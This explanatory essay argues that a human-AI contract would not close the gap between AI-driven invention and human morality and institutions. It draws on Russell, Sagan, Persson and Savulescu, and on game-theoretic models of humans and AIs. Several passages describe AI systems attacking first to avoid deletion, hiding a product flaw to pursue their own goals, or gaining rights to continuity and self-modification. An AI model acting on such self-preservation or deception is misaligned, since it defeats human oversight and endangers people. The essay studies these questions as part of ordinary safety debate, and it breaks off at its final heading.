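# Technology outrunning human ethics and politics: the danger that remains when AI keeps its agreements

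## The claim and its terms

Some philosophers propose that humans and advanced AI systems should live together under a contract, legal or tacit, that gives both sides rights and duties and benefits both if they keep to it. In *Against Coercion*, for example, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes making it a crime to delete an AI system and expects scientific and economic abundance in return. Even if every AI system kept to such a contract, AI systems doing honest research for humans might produce new technology faster than human morality, law and politics can adjust, and people might then use it to do enormous harm. The worry that human power grows faster than human judgement is much older than AI.

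Suppose AI systems run a research firm that pays its taxes and honours every agreement. Over five years it sells humanity a better battery, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease and a vaccine that spreads from person to person like a cold, so that injecting a few thousand people protects a whole country. The firm's report on the vaccine is accurate, including a long chapter on what nobody has tested yet. A government facing an epidemic in its capital and an autumn election releases the vaccine within a month. No national law covers self-spreading vaccines, because none existed a year earlier, and no treaty obliges the government to ask its neighbours. The vaccine virus mutates and kills several million people, most of them abroad.

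The AI firm lied to nobody and broke no term of any contract. The claim that AI makes disasters of this sort more likely, contract or no contract, rests on four premises:

1. AI will greatly speed up the arrival of new technologies.
2. Human morality and institutions will not speed up as much.
3. The resulting gap raises the chance of catastrophe.
4. A contract between humans and AI does not close the gap.

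Someone can accept any one of these and reject the rest, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### Evidence for and against the premises

Premise 1 is that AI will cause *technological acceleration*, a large rise in the rate at which new technologies appear, by doing much of the research. Measurements of research speed, economic models and scenarios are all relevant to this premise. In one scenario, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines up to a century's progress in biology in a decade.

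Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model when AI progress would accelerate without extra researchers or computing power. Their test is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in an input. Growth speeds up if algorithms that are 1% better make further improvements arrive more than 1% faster, and fizzles out if the effect is below 1%. Better algorithms affect later discoveries directly, because old ideas make new ones easier or harder to find, and indirectly, because more capable AI does more of the research. The total effect is the sum of the two. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone has been well below 1%, which is why steady progress there takes ever more effort. For AI, the model's threshold is a 15% rise in research productivity for each one-point gain on the Epoch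 Capabilities Index, a scale of AI ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising, though they call the calculation rough.

Premise 1 could still hold if that threshold is not met, because it requires a large rise in speed but not a self-reinforcing one. Nor would meeting the threshold prove the premise. AI could become very quick at improving AI (a "narrow" capability, in the paper's terms) without any vaccine arriving sooner.

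Premise 2 compares how fast technology advances with how fast *maturity* grows. Maturity is the ability of people and institutions to foresee, judge and restrain the uses of the power they hold. It has a moral part, such as whether a government cares about strangers abroad, and a political part, such as whether anyone could have stopped that government from acting. Where maturity falls behind, the result is *institutional lag*, the time between a technology's arrival and the arrival of rules and habits that manage it adequately. The sociologist William Ogburn wrote of "cultural lag". The current name is the "pacing problem", which *The Moral Check* (2026) credits to Collingridge (1980) and Marchant and colleagues (2011). *The Moral Check* pictures AI capability as an exponential curve and oversight as a straight line, which illustrates premise 2 but is not evidence for it.

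In the Blog of the APA's *Technological vs. Social Progress*, the technology ethicist Patrick Lin gives reasons to expect a lag. One company can field a new device without asking anybody, while reform in a democracy needs a coordinated push and meets opposition at every step. Technical knowledge also persists in the devices themselves, whereas people forget moral lessons between generations, sometimes terrible ones, and have to relearn them. Lin allows that the disconnect may be overstated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges the opposing case that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all acquired standards and regulators, and that institutions can restrict a dangerous product before the harm spreads. The claim can be tested against history, the recent record of governments, and experiments on whether AI improves human judgement, since AI might speed up ethical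 and political maturity too.

The first two premises are also in slight tension. Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could slow the deployment of AI even after the technical conditions for acceleration are met. For example, a state that is too slow to write rules for self-spreading vaccines may also take too long to license them.

Premise 3 needs support, because a gap harms nobody by itself. (The better battery also arrived before any law about it.) Danger can be measured by the *hazard rate*, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time or per invention, given that none has happened yet. The choice of unit affects whether speed appears to add risk. If every invention carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the yearly chance is about 1% at ten inventions a year and about 9.5% at a hundred. But a civilisation that makes a thousand inventions has the same chance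 of surviving them all, about 37%, whether it takes a century or a decade. Speed increases the total risk only if it raises the chance *per invention*, perhaps because the next invention arrives before anyone has finished testing the last one. Speed could also lower that chance if the protective inventions come first. *Differential technology development* is the deliberate attempt to bring this about by speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

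A related term is *backfire*, which means that progress intended to help leaves people worse off than slower progress would have. The millions of deaths in the vaccine case are therefore not enough to show a backfire, because the epidemic was also killing people and would have killed more during a year's delay. Philosophical argument, mathematical models and historical cases all bear on premise 3, and none of them can replace the others. For example, a model can be used to work out what follows from a hazard rate, but the rate itself has to come from elsewhere.

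Premise 4 depends on what the contract says and whom it binds. Sekatskaya expects AI citizens to refuse to serve people who act in bad faith. That would stop some buyers, but probably not a frightened government that means well.

### Four sources of harm

Pessimists about AI make this argument about as often as the better-known one, that AI will escape human control. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, found 11 chains of argument from 10 speakers in which technology outgrows human wisdom and oversight, and 10 chains from 10 speakers in which self-improving AI breaks free. These counts measure only how popular the arguments are, but people who hear both may well confuse them and assume that a remedy for one is a remedy for both.

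*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), sorts risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The vaccine can go wrong in four ways that follow this division.

The AI firm might hide a flaw in the vaccine because a smaller human population suits its plans. This would be *deliberate AI harm*, which is harm that an AI system causes in pursuit of its own goals. Shah and colleagues use the wider term "misalignment", which also includes an AI system knowingly giving its overseers wrong answers. Alternatively, the firm might be honest, but an army might turn the self-spreading design into a weapon. This would be *misuse*, which is harm that people do on purpose with a technology. Shah and colleagues count something as misuse only if it goes against the developer's wishes. The broader definition is better here because a government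 could own the AI and use it exactly as designed to oppress people.

In an accident, everyone wants the vaccine to work, but it mutates. In the remaining case, two rival governments know the vaccine is half-tested and would rather wait, but both release it because neither will let the other's economy recover first. Nobody intends the result, and replacing one minister with a wiser one might not prevent it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that effects of this kind, such as AI unsettling nuclear deterrence, fit neither "misuse" nor "accident". Shah and colleagues call them structural risks and warn that many real cases will be mixtures. The original vaccine story is a mixture of accident and haste.

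A contract with AI is meant to prevent AI from deliberately causing harm. The claim that technology is outrunning human maturity covers the other dangers, which are misuse, accidents, and hasty or competitive decisions that lead to results nobody wanted.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) support the claim about misuse in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They argue that if AI surpasses humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work, succeeding in making it do what people want creates a catastrophic risk of its own. A would-be dictator, for example, needs a system that reliably follows instructions. They conclude that many current techniques for making AI reliable plausibly increase the danger. The argument applies only partly to AI systems that work under contract, because a partner with rights can refuse a job, while a perfectly obedient system can't. The risk of misuse under contract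 therefore depends heavily on what AI systems would agree to sell.

Accidents look less threatening, as long as there is time to prevent them. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on AI's mistakes. But testing and staged release take calendar time, and Shah and colleagues also say that runaway acceleration would leave very little time to notice problems and react. They leave structural risks out of their plan because a developer can do little about them. The remedy is often new norms or institutions, which will arrive late if premise 2 is right.

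### Russell and Sagan

*Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, answered a cheerful essay on the scientific future by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Russell based his argument on instinct. In a stable environment, an animal's appetites come into balance with its circumstances. Wolves need a fierce hunger because food is hard to get, and their descendants, dogs, overeat when they can. Russell thought science had changed human circumstances just as suddenly, and that people fight too much for the same reason. He considered an injection that would fill the world's rulers with benevolence, but he saw that the physiologists would have to take it first. Otherwise they would prefer the titles and fortunes they could get by injecting recruits with ferocity.

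A quarter of a century later, after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Russell put the point in the form that people still repeat. In a chapter of *The Impact of Science on Society* that he first gave as a lecture in November 1949, he described a race between people's "skill as to means" and their "folly as to ends". He argued that if the folly is great enough, every gain in skill makes things worse, and that humanity had survived so far through ignorance and incompetence.

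The same book contains evidence on the other side. Russell observed that science had not yet made war deadlier, because medicine and hygiene had offset the better weapons. He also wrote that within fifty years people must choose between "Reason and Death", where reason meant accepting the law of an international authority. The fifty years ended around the turn of the century with neither a world authority nor extinction. That counts against his forecast more than his argument, since a world with a 1% chance of catastrophe every year would still get through fifty years about three times in five.

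His remedy was also dangerous. In 1924 he expected world government to come by force and to begin as a tyranny, which would soften once the rulers felt secure. If it did not soften, the result would be *lock-in*, which can be a catastrophe even if it kills nobody. Lock-in means that a decision or set of values is so entrenched that later generations cannot change it.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), blamed the danger on humans having become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". He imagined many planets reaching a "time of perils", in which a species acquires the means to destroy itself and either sets limits on what it may do or perishes. The dates he collected are more useful than the phrase. Chemists invented CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators, in the 1920s and 1930s. Scientists found in 1974 that CFCs attack the ozone layer, and a worldwide ban was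 taking effect fifteen years later. After nuclear weapons were invented, it took 38 years to understand what a large nuclear war would do to the whole planet.

On these dates, most of the lag over CFCs came from ignorance, and governments acted fairly fast once they knew. This matters for premise 2 because faster science could shorten the period of ignorance even if politics moved no faster. Sagan recognized this, writing that the warnings also come from science and that the threats and the means of avoiding them are "racing neck and neck". He rejected a retreat from technology because it would give great power to whoever enforced it and would not last. He hoped instead for settlements on other planets, so that one mistake could not wipe out everyone.

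### Why maturity is hard to measure

Russell remarked in *Knowledge and Wisdom* that most people would agree that knowledge has grown without a matching growth in wisdom, but that the agreement ends when anyone tries to define wisdom. His own first ingredient was a sense of proportion, the capacity to weigh all the important factors in a problem, and nobody has a unit for measuring it. To say that the gap between technology and maturity is *widening*, one needs both on comparable scales. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states this condition but offers no calibrated measure of how well institutions work.

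Researchers therefore use stand-ins, mostly for the political part. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) divides a country's readiness for AI-related shocks into vulnerability (background conditions that expose it to harm), coping capacity (what it can do in the immediate aftermath) and adaptive capacity (its longer-term policies). Tax revenue as a share of the economy can stand for state capacity. Stockpiles of medicines and the screening of synthetic DNA orders can indicate readiness for biological attacks. Some measures are very indirect, such as using the number of people in a country who use the code-sharing site GitHub to estimate its supply of security professionals, who would be needed in a cyberattack.

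When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they did not attempt an overall score. They had no baseline for adequate resilience, up-to-date figures were often hard to find, and many of their sources were country rankings. Rankings are poorly suited to this question because Australia could hold its place for twenty years while every country on the list fell further behind the technology.

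*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) lists several other indices, among them the Oxford Insights index, which rates 188 countries on their governments' capacity to implement AI, and the International Monetary Fund's, which covers digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. A country can score well on capacity to implement AI by adopting it quickly, but quick adoption belongs under premise 1. *The Sentience Readiness Index* itself comes closer to measuring the moral part of maturity, since it rates whether countries are preparing to deal with claims that AI systems are sentient, though that is one moral question among many.

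Institutional lag is easier to measure because it can be counted in years. Anyone can date an invention, the discovery of its danger and the first binding rule, as Sagan did for CFCs. Counting years was supposed to avoid judgement, but the definition of lag includes the word "adequately", so some judgement is still needed to decide whether the rule was any good.

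## What a contract between humans and AIs would and would not prevent

Premise 4, that a contract does not close the gap, is easiest to test on a contract worked out in detail. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose giving advanced AI systems three legal powers that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue anyone who damages them or their property. They argue that these rights would make humans safer, so their case does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve kindness.

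### How trade could keep the peace

The argument concerns AI systems that have goals at least partly different from human goals, can anticipate what others will do, and are moderately powerful, meaning they might win or lose a fight with humanity. Under present law, such a system belongs to the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to delete or retrain the AI it has, and the police and courts would back the company. The AI can't achieve its goals if it is deleted, so it has a reason to strike first. Humans can work this out too, which gives them a reason to strike even earlier.

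Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AIs as a game with invented payoffs. Each side counts as a single player and can attack the other or leave it alone.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because punishment can't make things worse for an AI that already expects to be deleted.

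A promise not to delete AI systems doesn't reliably help either. Any gain to AIs from such a promise is an equal loss to humans, so AIs would expect humans to break it once keeping it became a serious burden. The two sides could also agree not to destroy each other, but nobody could enforce the agreement, because no court would be left to hear the case if one side broke it.

Salib and Goldstein propose a long series of small deals. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computer time to use for its own purposes. A court can enforce a deal like that. In their model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side, while a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack ends the game, while the deals can go on. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, so if neither side can foresee an end to the trading, both do better by keeping the peace.

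Even with a contract, a side that expects an attack does best by attacking first, so peace is not guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, because giving something up would signal that humans intend to trade.

They also use an example to show why even rivals who distrust each other should prefer a settlement. Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of the world's resources, and each side had an even chance of winning. The winner would get the remaining 80%, so each side expects 40% from fighting. A peaceful division can give both sides their 40% and leave another 20% to bargain over. AIs that accepted 45%, with 55% for humans, would still get more than they could expect from war.

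An economist, Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, finds reasons for restraint even in an AI that is much stronger than humanity and cares nothing for it. If people can flee to a rival AI, then robbing them too heavily drives away the AI's future income. If they can't flee, a patient AI will still leave them part of what they make, because ruined people produce less to take. And no AI can steal goods that do not exist yet, so people can threaten to produce only what they need to live on unless it pays in advance. In Thompson's model the worst outcome requires an AI that humans can neither punish nor escape, and that does not care about the future. (Some of the other outcomes are not very pleasant. One of them is life under a rational autocrat.)

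These are all simple models with assumed payoffs, and they show that peace is possible, not that it is likely. But suppose they are right and AIs do keep the peace.

### Sekatskaya's contract

Sekatskaya's proposal, the Synthetic Social Contract, starts from the same fear, that AI's main reason to seize power is that humans can turn it off. It would give AI systems at least two rights. One is a right to continuity, on which she bases her ban on deletion. The other is ownership of their weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) and of the computing resources they need to exist. Humans could not take these away, just as they could not take away a person's right to their own body. In return, AI systems would pay taxes and be legally responsible for their actions.

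In Sekatskaya's preferred explanation, a superintelligent AI might stay loyal once it was safe because it had human-friendly values and regarded them as part of itself. A person who loves babies would refuse a pill that made them enjoy killing babies, even if offered a reward, and an AI might refuse to delete its own moral sense for the same reason.

The other answers do not require a moral sense. There would be many AI systems, and each would need the law's protection against the others, so they would join with humans against any that attempted a takeover. They would probably start with complicated goals that overlap with human ones, because they would have learned from the whole record of human culture. War would also endanger the power grids and chip factories that AIs depend on. Sekatskaya accepts that robots may eventually run the factories, which would weaken this last reason. She does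 not claim that the contract guarantees peace.

### Payment in discoveries

In both proposals, scientific advances are part of what AIs give humans in exchange for rights. Sekatskaya expects AIs to provide abundance in return for the infrastructure that humans maintain. Salib and Goldstein write of humans obtaining "one vaccine, then another, then another", and expect a steady supply of AI innovations to speed up growth in the ordinary human economy. Salib gave Filan a shorter version in the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*: "we slow them down, they speed us up".

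A contract that works as intended would therefore contribute to technological acceleration, though companies that own their AI systems outright can sell discoveries too. But it might also slow invention, because, as Filan pointed out, companies may stop building AIs if they can't profit from them. Salib agreed that companies would either avoid building AIs that qualify for rights or move to another jurisdiction, and suggested that AIs could owe their makers a share of their revenue up to some limit. It is hard to tell whether rights would raise or lower the overall pace of invention, but neither proposal would keep it near today's.

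Neither proposal fully counts the harm that people may do to one another with what they buy. Salib and Goldstein call misuse a serious problem but deliberately set most of it aside to concentrate on AI systems with their own goals. Their model also could not show this harm, because it treats all humans as one player. If an AI sells a weapon to one country and that country uses it on another, the sale still counts in the model as a completed deal, worth 3 to "humans". They do note that two hostile groups of people might each build an AI loyal to themselves, and that the AIs would then be in conflict too.

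Salib and Goldstein end their article with the risks of granting AIs rights, but they examine only the risk that AIs might use their wealth to become strong enough to turn on humanity. They conclude that rights, where they make any difference, are more likely to reduce the threat of conflict with AI than to increase it. Someone could accept this and still think that the contract raises the total danger, if people could do enough harm with the inventions it brings.

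The article touches on pace once, when Salib and Goldstein worry that human skills could lose their value within years instead of decades, faster than people can retrain. They reply that new technology, such as brain-computer implants, might also help people adapt faster. Their worry is about whether people will find work, and has little bearing on what people might do with a new virus.

In the interview, Filan asked whether humans and AIs should hold small contests to find out who would win a real war, much as the superpowers' proxy wars may have done in the Cold War. Salib answered that fights break out when two sides estimate their chances differently, and agreed with Filan that good tests of AI capabilities would supply the same information more peacefully. Because they were discussing conflict between humans and AIs, the exchange has limited relevance to wars in which people on both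 sides use weapons that AIs designed.

Sekatskaya does consider some of the harm people do to each other. She expects that her AI citizens would deal with deepfakes, automated fraud and cybercrime by refusing to serve people acting in bad faith. Unlike the vaccine disaster, all three have a culprit.

### Testing whether the dangers are separate

Acceleration and hostile AI are separate dangers if each would remain without the other.

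Suppose no AI is hostile, and all of them keep their promises and take nothing that humans don't want to give. A government could still release a half-tested vaccine, because its haste had nothing to do with the AI's goals. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) describes this as an old pattern: when technology amplifies human power faster than collective governance can grow, people adopt strategies that are locally rational but globally destructive, "even in the absence of malicious intent".

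Now suppose instead that AIs are hostile but do not speed up technology. The company still wants to delete its AI, and the AI still wants to avoid deletion. Salib and Goldstein's table does not depend on the rate of invention, so both sides still attack. Moderately powerful AIs could do this without new weapons, using cyberattacks, drones, and chemical or biological agents that people already know how to make.

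Each danger can therefore exist without the other, though removing hostility would probably make acceleration somewhat safer, since an honest supplier reports flaws that a hostile one would hide. The test doesn't measure how large either danger is or prove that faster progress is worse than slower progress.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) comes close to stating the danger. It predicts a hundred years of technological development in less than a decade, while good decisions remain "bottlenecked by the speed of human brains" and by institutional timetables, even with superintelligent advisers. Institutions usually learn by trial and error over a human lifetime, which would be too slow. This would be equally true under a contract, because a contract would not speed up brains or parliaments. But the paper expressly does not argue that the accelerated rate would be *worse* than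 the usual one, so anyone who wants to establish premise 3 has to argue for that separately.

### How acceleration could break the contract

The dangers are separate, but they can make each other worse. Rapid change threatens the balance of power that keeps humans and AIs at peace.

Suppose the war destroys 20% of resources, and AIs are improving so fast that in a few years they will win three times out of four. AIs will then expect 60% from a war and humans only 20%. Peace would save the 20% that war destroys, but even if humans got all of it, they would have only 40% of the total. They can already expect 40% if they attack today, when the odds are even. Waiting therefore gains them nothing and may halve their share, unless AIs can credibly promise to be generous later. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's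 fear of a rising Athens. They think positive-sum trade can avoid it, because peace then offers more than a share of a fixed stock. The faster the balance shifts, however, the larger the gains from trade must be to make up for what humans lose by waiting.

For this reason they would not give AIs a right to improve themselves. Sekatskaya leans toward such a right, because she thinks AI systems can hold human-friendly values freely only if they have the right to modify themselves in response to their own experience and reasoning. This right would probably affect the pace of change more than any other.

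Acceleration could also end the trading. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might hire humans even after becoming better than humans at every job. They compare this to a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour, but saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its machines and save the chips for work it values more. But if the AI is short of something humans need to survive, such as energy, it has no reason to keep them. If both sides foresaw this, each would have a reason to fight now, because it would expect the other to strike first if it waited. Salib accepted this in the interview with Filan and said the right amount of worry was "medium".

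Humans can also undermine the contract, because an AI that expects them to destroy civilisation soon has less reason to keep cooperating. Suppose every deal in the model carries a small chance, *p*, that people will destroy civilisation with what they have just bought, which would end all deals. Each side can then expect about 1/*p* deals, worth 3/*p* in total. That beats the 5,000 from a surprise attack only if *p* is below 0.06%, or about one in 1,667. Above that threshold, no number of rounds is enough to make cooperation the better choice. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future deals would, in general, simply mean that cooperation needs more rounds to win, but this is true only of mild discounting. Their payoffs are only illustrative, so the 0.06% means nothing in itself. The general rule is that the risk per deal has to stay below the gain from one deal divided by the gain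 from attacking.

Some measures that protect humans from AI could make this risk larger. To keep AIs from becoming too strong, Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans build defences, perhaps including an emergency system that could cripple the world's production of advanced chips. Using the system would hurt AIs much more than humans, so having it might deter an attack. But one government might be tempted to control it, or its rivals to destroy it.

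### Whether loyal AIs would refuse dangerous requests

A defender of the contract can reply that loyal AIs would refuse to sell anything too dangerous. This has the advantage of not requiring a law. AIs might also have a selfish reason to refuse, since people who die can no longer buy from them. Thompson's all-powerful AI does not steal everything because it lives off the output of all humanity, and by the same reasoning it should not sell people the means to destroy themselves.

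But that reasoning holds only if there is just one AI. If a thousand AIs share the human market equally, the one that sells the risky vaccine collects the whole price and bears about a thousandth of the lost future trade. Sekatskaya relies on a variety of AIs to police one another, and Thompson's humans protect themselves from a greedy AI by switching to a competitor. But a government refused by one AI can also switch to another. Policing by other AIs would help only if they agreed on which sales to forbid and had the authority to stop those sales.

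To refuse, a seller must also recognise the danger. A buyer might order three harmless components from three different firms, or ask for something with a good purpose and keep the knowledge afterwards. Lawmakers could require AIs to take reasonable precautions, as manufacturers already must, and courts could punish careless sellers. Damages work well for a faulty battery, but for several million deaths they would exceed anything the seller owned, and after a large enough disaster there might be no court to award them. Salib and Goldstein raise the same objection to a contract not to go to war.

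States outside the contract are a harder problem, because the contract would bind only the citizens and AIs of the countries that adopted it. A government elsewhere that wanted a dangerous technology could keep an AI that had no legal right to refuse, provided it could control the AI. Countries inside the contract might then feel pressure to buy the same technology in self-defence.

### Whether the contract could limit the pace of discovery

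If refusal is too unreliable, the contract might limit the speed of AI progress. Salib and Goldstein already attach duties to AI rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own capabilities without human oversight, and it might have to log how it used its computing power. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI become ungovernable, because violations would often do no immediate damage. In the interview, Salib went further and suggested that the first highly capable AIs might receive rights only if they complied with rules that would "slow but not stop AI progress". An AI might agree to this if it preferred a smaller but safer gain to the risk of war.

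These terms limit how quickly AIs become more capable, and so indirectly what they can discover, but they do not limit what AIs sell. An AI whose abilities stayed the same for ten years could still design a new virus every week.

A limit on discoveries would need different terms. For example, AIs might have to wait a year between finishing a design and selling it, or might be forbidden to sell any self-spreading organism without the consent of neighbouring countries. Both parties to the sale would lose by such terms, because the AI would earn less and the buyer would have to wait for the cure. The terms would benefit people abroad whom the product might have killed, but those people are not party to the deal. Their protection has to come from legislation, which is likely to be slow if premise 2 is right.

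Legislators would have to pass a waiting period only once, and it could cover inventions that nobody had thought of at the time. Officials would not need to understand each new product on the day it appeared. But delay can also cause deaths, so a government in an epidemic would be under heavy pressure to make an exception.

A limit on sales would also weaken the incentive to keep the peace. Salib told Filan that a tax on AI transactions would make deals slightly rarer, which could push the two sides into war if cooperation was only just worthwhile. A waiting period or a quota would have a similar effect. If it halved the number of deals in a year, the 1,667th deal would take twice as long to arrive. Limits on AI self-improvement may strengthen the peace, because they postpone the day when AIs no longer need humans. Terms that protect people from AIs are therefore more compatible with the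 contract than terms that would protect people from one another's purchases.

A contract between humans and AIs would be enforceable only within a country's borders. Salib and Goldstein say that their model mainly describes decisions below the national level, where ordinary law works, and they leave the global governance of AI to others. Sekatskaya rejects a freeze on AI development because states that distrust each other would not keep to it, and the same distrust would affect a limit on discoveries. Inspectors could probably spot a forbidden vaccine on sale more easily than a secret training run, but a state could hide a new weapon just as well as an AI. Only agreements among themselves would bind rival states, and a contract with AIs cannot replace those agreements.

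### Whether trade makes people peaceful

The remaining hope is that this trade would make people less inclined to fight. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has this effect. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite.

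In these cases, the people who traded might otherwise have fought each other. Under the contract, the new trade is between humans and AIs. Two countries that could buy almost everything from AIs might buy less from each other, and would then have less to lose from a war. This is a guess, as is the assumption that trade with AIs would make countries friendlier to one another.

The bargaining example also applies to two countries. If war would destroy 20% of what they have and each would win half the time, they should be able to make a deal. New technology can make a deal harder to reach by making war less destructive. If a new weapon wins quickly and destroys only 2%, a deal saves just 2%, so a small misunderstanding could be enough to cause a war. New technology can also make the outcome of a war harder to predict. If new weapons arrive faster than generals can assess them, each country might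 believe that it would win 70% of the time. If war still destroys 20%, each would then expect 56% of the total from fighting. Those shares add up to 112%, so no division could satisfy both.

Salib mentioned two other causes of war in the interview: leaders who gain personally from a war that is bad for their country, and prizes that two sides can't share, such as being the only superpower. A country that expected AI-made inventions to give it a permanent lead might see that lead as such a prize. Trade can calm rival states without a signed or enforced agreement, but only as long as they depend on each other. Trade would also have made no difference in the case of the vaccine, because the government that released it was not at war with anyone.

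## The philosophical argument that human morality lags behind human power

The government that released the self-spreading vaccine cared more about its own capital than about foreigners who might die the following year. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that most people share this weakness, because human morality evolved for life in small groups. They turn Russell's complaint about skill and folly into a series of premises that critics can dispute one at a time.

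### A morality for small groups

For most of the past 150,000 years, people lived in close-knit groups and had only simple tools. In *Unfit for the future*, an article drawn from their book of the same name, Savulescu and Persson (2012) argue that human moral feelings still suit those conditions. In a group of 150 people or fewer, it was enough to feel bad about hurting one another, to help friends and to distrust strangers. Nobody had to consider people on other continents or in the next century, because nobody could affect them.

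People still have several emotional habits from that life. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and less responsible when thousands of others contribute to the same result. They care more about next week than about the distant future. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, add that sympathy hardly increases with the number of people suffering. One person suffering in plain view can arouse as much sympathy as a crowd, and far more than a statistic. The people the vaccine would kill were foreigners, known only as a statistic, and their deaths were some months away, so on this account the minister would have felt almost no reluctance to release it.

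The next premise is that harming people is easier than helping them. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, calls this "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, quickly saving about nine times as many people as a gunman had killed at Virginia Tech in 2007. Vaccines save even more people, because eradicating a disease also prevents deaths in later years.

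Persson and Savulescu reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that they are talking about opportunities. Anyone with a car could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but few people ever get the chance to save as many, because others must first be in danger. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed but stays up only if nearly all the cards remain in place. For the same reason, one act could cause "Ultimate Harm", their term for the end of all worthwhile life on Earth, but no single act could guarantee that such life continues.

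Harris is right about the total number of lives technology can save. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and if it would have kept killing at that rate, its eradication saves another three million every year. But that total grows only while there are people left to save, so the reply to Harris works for catastrophes that nobody survives. For smaller disasters, including the vaccine epidemic, the benefits of technology could still outweigh the harm.

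### More people able to do great harm

In the mid-twentieth century, a few states acquired weapons that could destroy civilisation. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will have comparable power, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. If they are right, technology is dangerous even if nobody becomes morally worse.

Suppose that each person with the means to kill millions has a one-in-100-million chance of using them in any given year. If a thousand people have the means, such an attack happens about once in 100,000 years. If ten million people have them, the chance of an attack is nearly 10% every year. These figures assume that people act independently and that the police stop nobody. Keeping the means out of most people's hands would reduce the risk even if human morality didn't improve.

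### What voters will not give up

Savulescu and Persson doubt that democracies can deal with threats like these. Their main example is climate change, which they compare to villagers overgrazing a shared pasture. A herdsman who holds back his cattle gains nothing unless he can trust the others to do the same, and trust becomes harder as the group grows. Laws could force everyone to hold back, but they would have to be tough, and politicians who propose tough laws lose elections when most of the people those laws would help live abroad or have not been born.

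A defender of democracy might appeal to the jury theorem, a mathematical result about majorities. If each of 10,001 voters has a 51% chance of choosing the better of two policies, the majority chooses it about 98% of the time. Savulescu and Persson point out that the theorem also works in reverse. If a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Both percentages are too extreme, though, because the theorem assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, and people who watch the same news do not.

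Climate change also does not fit well with the worry that technology changes too fast. Voters have had decades of warning about it, and if Savulescu and Persson are right about why voters have done too little, more time would not have been enough.

### Jonas on foresight and Anders on imagination

Two earlier philosophers, both German-born Jews who fled the Nazis, thought that technology had outgrown something other than kindness. For Hans Jonas, it was ethics itself. In *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture to a congress of scholars of religion in Los Angeles, Jonas (1972) attacked three assumptions that he found in all earlier moral thought: that the human condition is fixed, that people can easily tell what is good for humans, and that human actions have only a short reach. He thought that justice, charity and honesty still apply between neighbours, but that a growing realm of collective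 action now overshadows such dealings and that the old ethics cannot cover it.

Jonas concluded that power on this scale creates a duty to know what one's actions will do. No one can fulfil this duty completely, because our ability to predict a technology's effects lags behind our ability to build it. He therefore argued that people must also admit what they don't know and restrain themselves. He also saw a political problem, since people who do not exist yet cannot lobby for their interests.

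In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), Günther Anders attributed the gap to the limits of imagination, arguing that people can make far more than they can picture or feel. A crew can bomb hundreds of thousands of people, but nobody can mourn that many. Anders wanted people to deliberately exercise their moral imagination so that they could better grasp the scale of what they do.

Persson and Savulescu would suspect the minister of understanding the risk and not caring enough. Anders would say that she read the chapter on untested dangers but could not picture what it described. Jonas would fault her simply for acting when she knew that nobody could foresee the result. These differences matter because faster science might improve prediction, as it did when chemists discovered the danger of CFCs, but would not obviously make anyone care more.

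### Moral enhancement

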